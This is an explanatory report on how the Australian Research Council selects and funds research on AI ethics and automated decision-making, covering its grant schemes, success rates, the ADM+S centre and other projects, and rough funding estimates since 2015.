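# How the Australian Research Council funds research on AI ethics and automated decision-making

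## What is the Australian Research Council, and how does it choose what to fund?

The Australian Research Council (ARC) is the Australian Government agency that funds university research in every field except medicine. It operates under the Australian Research Council Act 2001 and reports to the Minister for Education. It awards competitive grants through a set of schemes called the National Competitive Grants Program (NCGP), worth about A$1 billion a year. The ARC reserves none of these schemes for artificial intelligence or its effects on society, so a philosopher who works on machine ethics or a lawyer who works on automated decision-making applies to the same schemes as a chemist. Automated decision-making is the use of software, from fixed rules to machine learning, to make or shape decisions about people.

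Under its *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026), the Australian Research Council (ARC) funds basic and applied research in all disciplines except medical research, which the National Health and Medical Research Council funds. The ARC does not fund experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new or better products. A team can win ARC money to study how a welfare agency's software makes decisions, but not simply to build the agency a better version.

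According to the Australian Research Council's *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (2026), the program accounts for only 7% of the Australian Government's spending on research and development, but more than a third of the competitive research income that universities receive from the government. From 2004 to 2024, the ARC awarded A$14.8 billion to more than 29,000 projects, chosen from some 126,000 applications. The average grant grew from A$440,000 in 2015 to A$720,000 in 2024, a rise of 63% against general inflation of 29%, so a given sum now pays for fewer projects.

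### The schemes

The ARC currently runs fifteen schemes, grouped into two programs, and will replace them with seven new ones from 2027. The Discovery Program funds researchers' own projects and fellowships, and the Linkage Program funds work with partner organisations. Most of the ARC's funding for research on the ethics, law and social effects of AI has come through six schemes.

| Scheme | Who may apply | Length | Usual size | Must partners contribute? | How often it runs |
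|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of Excellence (Linkage) | Large teams from several universities | 7 years | About A$30 million | Partners take part, on terms set for each round | Selected years; every third year from 2011 to 2020 |
| Discovery Projects | One or more researchers with a university post | Up to 5 years | A$30,000–500,000 a year; average about A$700,000 in total | No | Yearly |
| Linkage Projects | University researchers with at least one outside partner | 2–5 years | A$50,000–300,000 a year; average about A$500,000 in total | Yes, at least matching the ARC's money | Usually more than one round a year |
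| Australian Laureate Fellowships (Discovery) | Established researchers, from Australia or abroad | 5 years | Support for a professor's salary, two postdoctoral researchers and two research students, plus up to A$300,000 a year | No | Yearly |
| Future Fellowships (Discovery) | Mid-career researchers | 4 years | Salary plus up to A$60,000 a year | No | Yearly |
| Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA) | Researchers within a few years of their PhD | 3 years | Salary of A$126,693 a year plus up to A$50,000 a year | No | Yearly |

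The university is the formal applicant in all six, but they differ considerably in what the money can pay for. Under the Australian Research Council's *Discovery Program Grant Guidelines* (2025), a fellowship covers some or all of the researcher's own salary, and the holder must spend at least 80% of working time on the research. Discovery Projects and Linkage Projects pay for assistants, students, travel and some relief from teaching, but they cannot pay the salaries of the investigators who lead the work.

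Linkage Projects have the most demanding conditions. The Australian Research Council's *Linkage Program Grant Guidelines* (2025) require partners to contribute cash, goods or services worth at least as much as the ARC's grant, including cash worth at least a quarter of the grant. A team that asks the ARC for A$400,000 needs A$400,000 from its partners, including A$100,000 in cash. The cash requirement does not apply if every partner belongs to an exempt class, such as charities, non-profit bodies, museums and small businesses. In the first round of 2025, the ARC awarded a total of A$22 million to just over 40 projects, according to *ARC Discovery and Linkage Projects success*, a notice from The Waite, a research campus in Adelaide.

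Discovery Projects is the council's largest scheme. Its 2026 round provided more than A$370 million for 520 projects, according to the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2025).

### One application, from pitch to decision

Applicants to the 2025, 2026 and 2027 rounds of Discovery Projects had to pass through two stages. This would have applied, for example, to a legal scholar and a computer scientist who wanted to study how government agencies explain automated decisions to the people affected.

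The applicants' university first submits an expression of interest, a two-page pitch with no budget. Under the Australian Research Council's *Discovery Program Grant Guidelines (2024 edition)* (2024), applicants cannot later change the team, participating organisations or basic design given in this pitch. They may also name up to three people they do not want as assessors.

Three members of the College of Experts, a body of researchers whom the ARC appoints to judge applications, then score the pitch separately. The quality and innovation of the project count for 70% of the score, and the investigators' record and capability for 30%. According to the Australian Research Council's *Discovery Projects Expressions of Interest* (2025), staff adjust the scores for harsh and lenient assessors, average them, and rank the pitch against others in one of five disciplinary panels. The best in each panel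 go forward, which in the 2026 round meant 1,127 out of 4,063. Forty-three of these got through on a second look because their assessors had disagreed sharply and their median score was high enough, even though their average was not.

A shortlisted team writes a full application, which assessors treat as a new document. The weights change to 45% for project quality and innovation, 30% for the investigators, 15% for benefit and 10% for feasibility. The team adds a short statement in plain English on how the research serves the national interest. Specialists in the field may write detailed comments, and the applicants can answer them in a rejoinder but aren't told who wrote them. A Selection Advisory Committee reads all of this, gives its own scores, meets to rank the applications, and recommends which to fund, for how much and for how long. The ARC Board makes the decision. The 2026 round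 opened on 31 October 2024, and the ARC announced the first results about a year later, on 28 October 2025.

In the 2024 round, the last before the two-stage process, the ARC funded 421 of 2,590 applications, or 16.3%. Applicants had asked for A$1.65 billion and received A$220.2 million, InnovationAus reported. ARC Tracker, a Twitter account that has long criticised the agency, calculated that this was the lowest success rate since the scheme began in 2002. The Australian Research Council's *Review of the Discovery Projects 2-step application process* (2026) reports even lower rates of 12.9% for 2025 and 13.3% for 2026, with a few 2026 applications still under final checks.

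Those later figures count every two-page pitch as an application. A pitch takes little work to write, so many more people sent one. But the number of grants also went up, to 536 in 2025 and 538 in 2026. Of the teams that reached the full application stage in 2025, 47.3% won a grant.

The chance of success also depends on the panel, which matters for research that could go to more than one. In 2026 the success rate was 18.4% in humanities and creative arts, 12.2% in engineering and computing, and 11.3% in the social, behavioural and economic sciences. In 2024 the rates were much closer, at 16.8%, 16.2% and 15.3% respectively, and the gap between the humanities and the social sciences opened up only with the two-stage process. These figures fit poorly with the Australian Research Council's view that such differences are stable features of the disciplines. The humanities panel's rate moves easily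 because the panel is small, with 365 pitches in 2026, but the gap also appeared in 2025.

Two other findings in the review are relevant to research that combines law or philosophy with computing. Two-page pitches were often too short to explain a large interdisciplinary project, and some strong proposals scored poorly as pitches but well as full applications. Because only College members read the pitches, proposals in specialised or emerging fields may not have reached the people who knew those fields best.

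Applications that included a member of the College also succeeded more often in 2026, at a rate of 27.0% against 12.1% for the rest. The ARC attributes this to the members' eminence, and it keeps shortlisted members off the committee that judges full applications. Seniority alone can't explain a gap that size, since the rate for researchers with sixteen or more years' experience was 14.9%, but a stronger record might. The gap is also older than the two-stage process.

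Early-career researchers had the lowest success rate in Discovery Projects, at 5.4%, which is one reason DECRA matters to them. DECRA funded 200 of 1,534 applications (13.1%) in its 2026 round, according to the Australian Research Council's *Selection Report*.

The 2027 round of Discovery Projects, with results due in January 2027, is the last before the Australian Research Council returns to a single full application for 2028. According to the University of Queensland's *ARC Discovery Projects*, each chief investigator may join only one application, winners from the previous two rounds cannot take part, and more detailed feedback replaces the rejoinder.

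### How a subject gets its share

In a Discovery round, researchers propose what they want to study, and assessors rank each proposal against others in the same broad discipline. The ARC doesn't set an amount for AI ethics in advance. The number of proposals each panel shortlists is roughly proportional to the number it receives, though the humanities panel shortlisted somewhat more than its proportional share. A subject therefore gets more money if more people submit proposals on it and those proposals are about as good as the rest. Because ARC funding for a subject depends mostly on many separate judgments by peer reviewers, it can rise when academics' interests change, without any change in government policy. This is most true of the Discovery Program, which received 61% of the money the ARC awarded between 2002 and 2021, according to an evaluation by the consultants ACIL Allen that InnovationAus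 reported.

Government priorities have some influence. A proposal's potential contribution to them counts towards the 15% for benefit, and the Board considers the priorities again before it decides. The Centres of Excellence are the large exception, because a single centre, such as the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), costs as much as about forty average Discovery Projects. One decision to fund a centre can therefore outweigh years of decisions on smaller grants.

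The ARC tracks how much funding each subject receives using field of research codes, which applicants choose from a standard classification shared by Australia and New Zealand. According to the ARC's *Methodology and Data Notes*, applicants usually pick one to three detailed six-digit codes and state what percentage of the project belongs to each. The ARC adds up the percentages within each broad field and uses these totals to determine the project's primary field. It then classifies that field as either humanities, arts and social sciences (HASS) or science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

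If the legal scholar and the computer scientist mark their project as 60% law and 40% computing, it counts as HASS, but if they reverse the percentages, it counts as STEM. Philosophy, law, education and economics fall under HASS, while psychology and cognitive science fall under STEM. A total for HASS research on AI will therefore miss social and ethical work led from computing or psychology departments. The ARC also uses the codes to choose a proposal's panel and match it with assessors, so they affect the competition for funding as well as the statistics.

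### Who has the final say

Until mid-2024, the Minister for Education had to approve every grant. The ARC ran the peer review and made recommendations, which the minister could refuse.

In 2018 the public learned that Simon Birmingham, as education minister, had refused to fund 11 projects the ARC had recommended. The ARC confirmed this at Senate Estimates, the hearings where senators question officials about spending. The Australian Association for Research in Education (AARE) noted that all 11 were in the humanities and would have cost A$4.2 million in total. They came from the Discovery Projects, DECRA and Future Fellowships schemes. AARE, which represents researchers and was hardly neutral, objected to the refusals and to what it called disparaging comments by Birmingham about the projects' worth. The sum was tiny compared with the ARC's budget, but the refusals showed that a minister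 could overrule the results of expert assessment and ranking. Anyone proposing research on a politically awkward subject, including the government's own use of automated decisions, had reason to consider that risk.

A 2023 review of the ARC's governing Act led Parliament to amend it, and the changes took effect on 1 July 2024. An independent Board now approves grants under most schemes, including Discovery Projects, Linkage Projects and the fellowships. The minister can still block one of these grants, but only for reasons of security, defence or international relations, and must then inform the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security.

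The minister still approves funding for a few designated programs, including the Centres of Excellence. The minister also appoints the Board's members and approves the guidelines that set the criteria for each scheme.

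## Which research on AI ethics and automated decisions has it paid for?

The ARC's largest grant devoted wholly to this field went to ADM+S, the centre on automated decision-making led by RMIT University in Melbourne. Dan Tehan, then the education minister, announced the grant in October 2019. UNSW, one of the eight universities involved, put the planned budget at A$71.1 million over seven years. The federal government would provide A$31.8 million, and universities and partner organisations the other A$39.3 million, partly in kind. In-kind support is mostly the time of staff the universities already employ.

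The centre had 22 partner organisations at launch, according to FST Media, and 20 in 2025. They include the telecommunications company Telstra, the national broadcaster (the ABC), the Australian Red Cross, the German watchdog group AlgorithmWatch and Google Australia, whose search engine the centre studies.

Published figures for the ARC's share differ. The original award notice, the Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), gives A$31,783,576 and a term from August 2020 to August 2027. A revised notice, published under the same title in 2021, gives A$34,961,933.60, exactly 10% more. The larger figure is almost certainly the same grant with Australia's 10% goods and services tax added, since these notices include the tax "where applicable". The Australian Academy of Science's figure of A$33.4 million matches neither notice,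 but it may include later adjustments, since some ARC grants rise slightly after award. The original A$31.8 million is the safest figure for comparisons.

According to ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025*, the ARC provided A$5.5 million of the centre's A$7.3 million cash income that year, universities A$1.2 million and partners A$640,000. The centre spent A$7.7 million, including A$5.6 million on salaries, and ended the year with A$9.9 million unspent and about twenty months left to run. Its staff had also won A$30.6 million in additional research income since 2020, nearly as much as the original ARC grant.

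ADM+S has about 230 members, among them lawyers, sociologists, anthropologists and computer scientists, and divides its work into four research programs:

- **Data** covers how organisations collect, store and share the information that automated systems use.
- **Machines** covers which values, such as fairness and accountability, designers should build into those systems, and how.
- **Institutions** covers law, regulation, courts and markets.
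- **People** covers how people make and use automated systems, and how social inequality shapes the results.

The researchers apply this work in four focus areas: news and media, health, social services, and "mobilities", which covers transport, energy and migration. The centre chose areas where automation is already common and where governments have long tried to limit social risks. In one project, research fellow Mardi Reardon-Smith has done fieldwork on the automated tools that Australians use to manage feral cats.

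### Search results, advertisements and government software

One early ADM+S project tested the common fear that search engines feed political division by showing people different results according to who they are. Over 12 months from July 2021, researchers collected more than 350 million search results from over 1,000 participants. For generic queries, they found very little personalisation in the major search engines, and most of it matched results to the user's location.

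That is only partly reassuring, because people choose their own search terms. Someone who distrusts electric cars and someone who wants to buy one may type different questions and get different answers, even if the search engine has no data about either of them. The second phase of the project therefore uses AI to simulate the queries that different people might type, and compares the results. The team has not yet decided how to check that these simulated queries resemble real ones.

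Researchers at the Australian Ad Observatory asked volunteers to donate the online advertisements they saw, because an advertisement aimed at one person is invisible to everyone else, including regulators. In the first phase, they collected 328,107 unique Facebook advertisements from 1,909 people. From this collection, Northcott, Sievert and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,703 advertisements for top-selling brands of unhealthy food, which 141 advertisers had placed in the feeds of 367 people.

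Researchers at the University of Queensland used the observatory's mobile toolkit for a much smaller study of alcohol and gambling. Facebook had tagged their ten participants with 89 advertising interests related to alcohol or gambling, according to FARE's *Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians most at risk*. A sample of ten can show that this tagging happens, but not how common it is. The larger collection has a similar limitation, because people who volunteer their advertisements may not be typical Facebook users.

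The observatory has since moved beyond Facebook, and in 2025 it worked with more than 400 people to capture advertisements on their phones, including those on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. During that year's federal election campaign, it found advertisements from third-party groups that looked like grassroots activism. ADM+S reports that ABC journalists have used the project for stories on illegal gambling advertisements and scams. In November 2025, the researchers gave the federal health department evidence on advertising for infant and toddler formula.

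Of the centre's research, its study of government software in New South Wales deals most directly with the subject the centre is named after. The ARC funded the centre, but the state's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, paid for the study. For *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) surveyed public bodies, searched their publications, and interviewed public servants for a few case studies. They counted any system that helped make an administrative decision affecting people, including simple software that only guides an official through the steps.

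Of 206 state departments and agencies, 77 replied and reported a total of 136 systems. Only 35 of the 128 local councils replied, and 14 of those reported a total of 77 systems. Some of the systems deeply affect people's lives, such as one reported by the prison service that helps to classify inmates. These numbers are a minimum because so many bodies didn't reply. The Ombudsman's office followed up with agencies after the survey closed, and the list it gave to Parliament in March 2024 had 275 systems, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector*.

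Cyber Daily reported that the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, called for mandatory reporting of such systems and was particularly concerned that fewer than half of the systems surveyed had any legal input at the design stage. It also reported that use of the systems was expected to rise by 50% over three years. Weatherall and colleagues were more careful about the increase, noting that about a third of the state systems were still planned, in development or on trial, but that some of these would replace older ones.

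### Has the centre changed policy?

The policy effects that ADM+S reports consist mostly of advice. In 2025 a federal parliamentary committee cited the centre's submission in its report on AI in the public sector. Six members joined the expert group for the Victorian Law Reform Commission's inquiry into AI in the courts. Three members advised the consultants Deloitte on their review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments for not meeting their obligations. Officials evidently find these researchers useful, but a citation or a meeting can't show that the advice changed a decision.

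ADM+S lists 32 policy documents and similar publications that cited its work in 2025, but 28 of them cite the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which is not mainly about automated decision-making. The index, produced in partnership with Telstra, surveys whether people can reach, afford and use the internet. It is influential, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics now includes it among its indicators. In 2025 the survey added questions on generative AI, which almost half of Australians had recently used, with large differences by age and education.

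### A second centre, on work

The Australian Research Council reports that on 5 December 2025 the minister approved A$34,847,731 for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Quality Work in a Digital Age. Curtin University in Perth leads the centre. Contributions from elsewhere bring its budget to A$94.6 million, according to the University of Queensland's *AI Network researchers celebrate ARC funding success* (2026). That makes it larger than ADM+S, at least before inflation, but only part of it concerns AI. Its general aim is to design technology and work systems so that jobs are healthy, inclusive and productive, according to the Australian Research Council's *8 new ARC Centres of Excellence set to transform Australia’s future*.

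The University of Queensland group leads the research on AI and automation. Three of the centre's 18 chief investigators work there: Tim Miller, from computer science, and Andrew Neal and Tim Ballard, from psychology. They will study how AI affects the quality of work and workers' wellbeing, and whether people lose skills when software takes over their tasks. Counting the whole A$34.8 million as money for AI ethics would overstate the ARC's support. The centre was due to start in 2026, so it is too early to judge its results.

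### Fellowships and smaller projects

Two fellowships fund research, in different disciplines, on when people should accept an AI system's decisions. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW, won one of 14 Australian Laureate Fellowships in July 2020, as UNSW's *CSE academic awarded Australian Laureate Fellowship* (2020) reported. The award is worth A$3,137,608 over five years. According to the Australian Research Council's *2020 Laureate Profile*, Walsh is studying how to make AI systems fair, explainable and auditable, how to protect privacy, and how to verify that the systems work as they should. The project should produce software tools and policy recommendations.

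Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University (ANU), won a Future Fellowship to study the power that governments and companies exercise through AI. People are increasingly unsure whether to accept that power, according to the project summary in Daily Nous' *Mid-Career Philosophers Win ARC Future Fellowships*. Lazar wants to know what would make it legitimate. A benefits system might be accurate, fair and open to audit but still lack legitimacy because nobody with proper authority had agreed to let it decide. CivicGraph, a website that republishes grant records, lists the award as A$1,082,198 on its page *Automatic Authorities*, and the fellowship appears to have run until July 2026.

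Samuel Baron, at the University of Melbourne, leads a Discovery Project from the 2026 round on how to explain AI decisions. One popular method is the counterfactual explanation, which might tell a rejected loan applicant that the bank's software would have approved the loan if they had earned A$5,000 more. Such explanations have critics, and Baron's team wants to develop an "interventionist" alternative, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Among Recent Discovery Grant Winners* (2025). In the philosophy of science, interventionists hold that one thing causes another if deliberately changing the first would change the second.

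Several grants deal with sexual harm and sexual rights online. Monash University has a Discovery Project on sexualised deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos of real people faked with AI. The award is A$299,550, according to CivicGraph's *Sexualised Deepfakes*, and the project runs from September 2023 to September 2026, according to Florida International University's *Sexualised Deepfakes*. Asher Flynn and colleagues at Monash used ARC money to interview victims and perpetrators, including about how perpetrators excuse what they do. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* describes this as the first research to interview both groups. A 2026 Future Fellowship also funds research on the causes of deepfake abuse, according to the Australian Research Council's *$344 million investment backs ambitious research across Australia*.

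Zahra Stardust, at Queensland University of Technology, has a DECRA from March 2026 to March 2029 on how online platforms moderate sexual content. Platforms rely heavily on automated systems for this, and under strict rules they can remove health information and sex education along with abuse. Stardust is working with health organisations, human rights lawyers and the people affected on guidelines for policymakers. The award was A$529,573 when the ARC announced it and has since risen to A$533,803, according to the Australian Research Council's *Safeguarding sexual and reproductive rights online*.

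The ARC awarded A$495,000 to a Linkage Project on socially responsible insurance in the age of AI, while Insurance Australia Group (IAG) added A$350,000 and ANU A$100,000, according to MINT Lab, Lazar's research group. Insurance spreads risk across many people. The better an insurer's software predicts who will claim, the more the insurer can charge those people, and the less risk is shared. IAG knows this business well, but it also has a commercial interest in what the researchers conclude. That tension is hard to avoid because the Linkage scheme requires partners to contribute.

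Other grants show how far individual curiosity can take the subject:

- Robert Sparrow of Monash leads a Discovery Project on AI and robots in agriculture, which CivicGraph lists under applied ethics. It will find out what problems farmers, rural communities and consumers expect, and how they would like to see them addressed.
- Greg Thompson, Kalervo Gulson and colleagues have a Discovery Project from 2024 to 2026 on giving more people a say in policy on AI in education, according to Research Data Australia's *Artificial intelligence in education*.
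- Victoria Lorrimar won A$1,148,446 for a four-year Future Fellowship on Australians who turn to generative AI for spiritual guidance, according to the University of Notre Dame Australia's *Notre Dame awarded ARC Future Fellowship to explore how AI impacts spirituality* (2026).

### How a centre's members win separate grants

Members of a large centre still apply to the ARC's other schemes. ADM+S members took part in twelve Discovery Projects in the 2025 round (ADM+S, 2024) and nine in the 2026 round (ADM+S, 2025). In 2025, two members also won Future Fellowships and two, including Stardust, won DECRAs.

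Not all of this research is about AI ethics. Judging by their titles, only four of the twelve projects in the 2025 round are about AI or automation. They cover generative AI in the creative industries, generative AI in academic writing, transparent AI in healthcare, and automated advertising. Others are about electricity infrastructure or children's gambling-like games. Three of the nine summaries from the 2026 round mention AI, and two of those projects are largely technical. One tries to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods plausibly, and the other is about commonsense reasoning.

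Some separate grants build on the centre's work. Nicholas Carah, Mark Andrejevic and Thao Phan, who won the advertising grant with Scott Wark, belong to the Ad Observatory team. Another Discovery Project, on Australians' experience of TikTok, uses data-donation tools from the Australian Internet Observatory, a research facility that ADM+S started. The ARC's money for the centre has therefore made other projects easier to carry out, a benefit that isn't reflected in the size of any single grant.

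### What the grants favour, and what they leave out

Media and online platforms get the most attention. They are one of ADM+S's four focus areas and the subject of its search and advertising studies, as well as the work on deepfakes and content moderation. Law and consumer protection are also prominent, and one of the twelve projects in the 2025 round proposes a "treating customers fairly" law for the financial industry. Research on automated welfare is mostly inside ADM+S, while research on work now has its own centre. Nearly all of these projects study systems that people already encounter, such as search engines and the systems used for insurance quotes and benefits decisions.

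None of them is mainly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, or about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Lazar's work comes closest. The MINT Lab page *Seth Lazar* describes part of it as "sociotechnical AI safety", but Google, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and others also fund the lab's projects, so the ARC may not be paying for that part. Jean Burgess and Aaron Snoswell of ADM+S have a grant with "AI alignment" in its title, but it is for research on the balance between editors' and audiences' values in personalised news, and the money comes from a Queensland–Bavaria research program.

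These examples are a small fraction of the projects the ARC has funded, so it may have funded others on alignment or catastrophic risk. A computer scientist could also be working on a closely related problem, such as how to verify what a system will do, without using either term.

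## How much money is involved, and how has it changed since 2015?

No official total exists for the ARC's spending on AI ethics or automated decision-making. Published figures support only a rough estimate of A$7 million to A$13 million a year in the mid-2020s, or around 1% of the National Competitive Grants Program (NCGP). The sum was probably much smaller in 2015, because the largest known grants all came later.

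The nearest official figure covers all AI research, and much of the money isn't from the ARC. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) lists more than A$362 million in AI grants from the ARC, the National Health and Medical Research Council, the Medical Research Future Fund and the Cooperative Research Centres, which bring researchers and businesses together. The plan gives only a total and doesn't specify the years it covers. The Australian Government (2026) repeated the figure in its reply to a Senate inquiry, also without a breakdown.

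Funding for the social and ethical work is hard to total because the ARC's statistics depend on field codes, and this work is spread across many of them. CivicGraph lists Heather Ford's Future Fellowship, on how systems such as Siri and ChatGPT produce their answers, under communication and media studies. The government's grants register lists ADM+S as humanities, arts and social sciences research. The University of Southern Queensland's *460805. Fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems* places the code of that name under human-centred computing, outside the AI group. Adding up the AI codes would therefore count mostly technical research and miss much of the social and ethical work.

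### What the AI codes add up to

The best published series, in the Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025), has this limitation. It shows that the ARC awarded A$240 million under AI codes from 2010 to 2023, slightly more than the A$226 million for quantum physics. The Academy is more concerned about how the money is awarded than about the amount. Quantum physicists have had a succession of Centres of Excellence, while AI researchers have mostly won individual Discovery grants, which the Academy calls "ad hoc and atomised".

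The A$240 million total excludes ADM+S. Adding the centre's original A$31.8 million would raise it by 13%, but would do little to address the Academy's complaint, which is mainly about Australia's capability in the basic science of AI.

The Academy shows the yearly amounts only in a chart. The chart's scale stops at A$40 million, so the highest year was probably below that. The yearly average was about A$17 million. Single years can be misleading because the Australian Research Council assigns a grant's full value to the year it starts, so ADM+S would have added nearly A$32 million to the 2020 total and nothing to the next six years.

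The code for artificial intelligence (AI) may also be wrong. The Academy gives 4601 as the current code, but Griffith University's *ANZSRC 2020 Fields of Research Codes* lists 4601 as applied computing and 4602 as AI. A misprint would not affect the totals, but if the Academy used 4601 to select grants, it counted applied computing and missed AI.

Even then, most of the A$240 million would be unaffected, because an error would change only the last year or two of the series. According to the Australian Research Council's *Grants Dataset*, applications moved to the new codes only from mid-2021, and Discovery Projects starting in 2022 still used the old ones.

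It would matter more for the Academy's other finding, that 16% of projects under AI codes won funding in 2024, because applicants that year used the new codes. That rate is low, as the Academy says, but the rate for all Discovery Projects in the 2024 round was also 16%, so there's no sign that assessors were harder on AI than on other subjects.

### How large is this beside the rest of the program?

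The yearly averages are small compared with the NCGP's budget of about A$1 billion.

| | Total from the ARC | Period | Average per year | Share of A$1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants under AI codes | A$240 million | 2010–2023 | A$17 million | 1.7% |
| Grants under quantum physics codes | A$226 million | 2010–2023 | A$16 million | 1.6% |
| ADM+S | A$31.8 million | 2020–2027 | A$4.5 million | 0.5% |

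These percentages are slightly too low for the earlier years, when the ARC had less to award. The ARC awarded A$14.8 billion in grants from 2004 to 2024, or about A$705 million a year. Based on that average, the share for AI codes would be 2.4%.

ADM+S accounts for a larger share of humanities and social sciences funding than of the NCGP as a whole. The humanities and social sciences have received about 20% of NCGP funding since 2023, according to the *Policy Review of the National Competitive Grants Program* by Innovative Research Universities (IRU), a group of seven universities. On an annual budget of A$1 billion, that is A$200 million a year for all these fields, including law, philosophy, education and economics. ADM+S receives a little over 2% of that amount.

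The IRU wants the ARC to investigate whether the 80:20 split between STEM and HASS holds back interdisciplinary research. It points out that, outside health, 62% of academics with teaching roles in 2022 worked in HASS. The IRU has an interest in the answer, because about two-thirds of NCGP funding goes to the Group of Eight, a rival association. The 20% share does not show that assessors are biased against HASS, since the humanities panel had the higher success rate in the 2026 Discovery round and philosophers seldom need to request funding for laboratories.

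### Sixteen projects from 2024

Future Campus' *Smart ARC funding for AI* lists sixteen AI-related projects from the 2024 Discovery round, worth A$8.33 million in total. That is about 4% of both the round's 421 projects and its A$220.2 million in funding.

Most of the sixteen use AI for some other purpose, such as tracking grass pollen, predicting chemical reactions or warning people that they are at risk of falling. How many concern ethics or social effects depends on where one draws the line:

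- **Two** fit easily. Kalervo Gulson is studying policies for AI in schools, and Patrick Stokes is studying the use of AI to "reuse and interact" with the digital remains of dead people.
- **Five** fit if one adds the other education projects, which are about AI tools for teaching, what teachers need to understand about AI, and how to assess writing that students produce with its help.
- **Eight** fit if one also adds Colin Klein's project on whether artificial intelligence is equivalent to human intelligence, one on audio description of visual media, and one on climate risks in remote First Nations communities.

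If each project received the list's average of about A$520,000, the total would be A$1 million on the narrowest reading and A$4.2 million on the broadest, or 0.5% to 1.9% of the round.

The list may be incomplete. It contains almost no basic research on machine learning, although information and computing sciences was among the three most successful fields that year, according to InnovationAus. Future Campus may have picked out projects that mention "artificial intelligence" and missed those that use more specific terms.

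There is no comparable count for the next two rounds. *Over $370 million invested in fundamental research to advance Australia’s knowledge*, the Australian Research Council's announcement of the 2026 results, mentions a project on workplace fatigue in the age of AI but gives no total for AI projects. The counts from ADM+S cover only its own members.

Total funding for Discovery Projects did grow, however, from A$220.2 million in 2024 to about A$342 million in 2025 (a figure from ADM+S) and more than A$370 million in 2026. If AI-related projects had kept their 2024 share, their funding would have risen from A$8.33 million to about A$14 million in 2026 through the scheme's growth alone. Much of that growth was a recovery, since the 2024 total was the lowest since the scheme's first round in 2002.

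### How to make a better estimate

Anyone willing to read a few hundred project summaries could improve on these figures. The ARC's public database, Grants Search, holds 34,977 grants, and each record includes a summary, the scheme, the starting year, the primary field and the amount. The Australian Research Council explains how to combine keywords with filters, so a first search might be:

`("artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning" OR "automated decision-making") => year-from="2015"`

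The results can go into a spreadsheet. The next step is to read each summary, remove the projects that only use AI as a tool, and add up the funding for the rest by starting year. It's best to use the amount the ARC first announced, because the current amount includes later adjustments for rising costs.

The reading matters because a single irrelevant grant can distort the total. A search for "artificial intelligence" finds a A$4.9 million research hub on tropical aquaculture, whose researchers will use AI to monitor the growth and health of farmed seafood. That grant is worth more than half the combined value of the sixteen projects on Future Campus's list. A search for "automated" finds two more hubs, together worth A$9.9 million, one on construction and one on protecting computer systems from quantum attacks. None of the three is about automated decisions that affect people's rights or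 benefits.

Narrow searches, by contrast, can leave out relevant projects. A search for "artificial intelligence" could miss summaries that use only the initials, as Ford's appears to. Summaries of studies on content moderation or targeted advertising may use neither the phrase nor the initials.

Searching by field code can't replace reading about each project. The database filters by four-digit primary field, so users can select human-centred computing but not the six-digit ethics code within it. Each grant's page lists its six-digit codes, but the ethics code may cover only a minor part of a project. A search by code back to 2015 also has to include both the old and new classifications.

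Until someone does this work, a rough estimate has to combine the 2024 list with the larger grants, which gives a total of between A$7 million and A$13 million a year. The narrowest reading of the list gives A$1 million for a Discovery round, and the broadest gives 1.9%, which would be about A$7 million of the larger 2026 round. ADM+S adds A$4.5 million a year. The fellowships held by Toby Walsh, Seth Lazar, Victoria Lorrimar and Zahra Stardust are together worth about A$1.4 million for each year they run, although they don't all run at the same time.

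That range could be too low because it leaves out Linkage Projects, any fellowships not named here, and the new centre on work. The centre's A$34.8 million would come to about A$5 million a year over seven years, only part of it for research on AI. The upper end is based on the assumption that the social share of the 2024 round held steady until 2026, which nobody has checked.

### What has changed since 2015

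The clearest change came in 2020, when ADM+S began. Walsh won his Laureate Fellowship the same year, and the other grants in the estimate are more recent. Funding for this field therefore seems to have jumped in 2020, with smaller grants added steadily since. Recent grants are easier to find than old ones, though, and searching the ARC's database for terms such as "big data" or "algorithms" might reveal more grants from before 2020.

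Part of any increase in dollars comes from the rising cost of research. The average NCGP grant grew by 63% between 2015 and 2024, so funding for a subject that won ten average grants in each of those years would have risen by 63% with no increase in projects. The number of projects is therefore a better measure of interest in a subject than the amount of money.

Until 2016, the government funded AI research through National ICT Australia (NICTA) as well as the ARC. NICTA was a research centre with machine learning as one of its five branches, and it then merged with CSIRO, the national science agency. If some of NICTA's researchers applied to the ARC for funding instead, ARC grants under the technical AI codes would have risen after 2016 even if total public support for AI research had not.

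### Compared with the AI Safety Institute

The government also funds work on AI risks directly, through the AI Safety Institute it announced in November 2025. According to the Australian Government, the institute receives A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The four-year funding averages about A$7.5 million a year, which is more than the ARC pays for ADM+S and close to the low end of the estimate for all ARC-funded research on AI ethics and automated decisions.

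The institute's budget included only A$3.5 million for what appears to have been its first financial year, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, written for the news agency AAP. She put the annual budget of its British counterpart at A$120 million, about sixteen times the Australian institute's yearly average. David Pocock, an independent senator, criticised the difference at a Senate hearing. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the institute would grow stronger over time.

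The two kinds of spending pay for different work. The institute's staff test the most advanced AI models and advise ministers and regulators, so they work on some risks that ARC-funded researchers have mostly not studied. The institute's staff answer to a government department, whereas ARC grant holders choose their own questions and can study the government itself.

### Does the research pay for itself?

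The Australian Research Council estimates that research funded through the NCGP has generated A$3.32 for every dollar invested. The figure comes from ACIL Allen's evaluation of grants from 2002 to 2021. It is an average across all fields, so it can't be used as the return on research into AI or AI ethics. ADM+S had been running for little more than a year when the period ended, and several of the other grants in this field had not begun.

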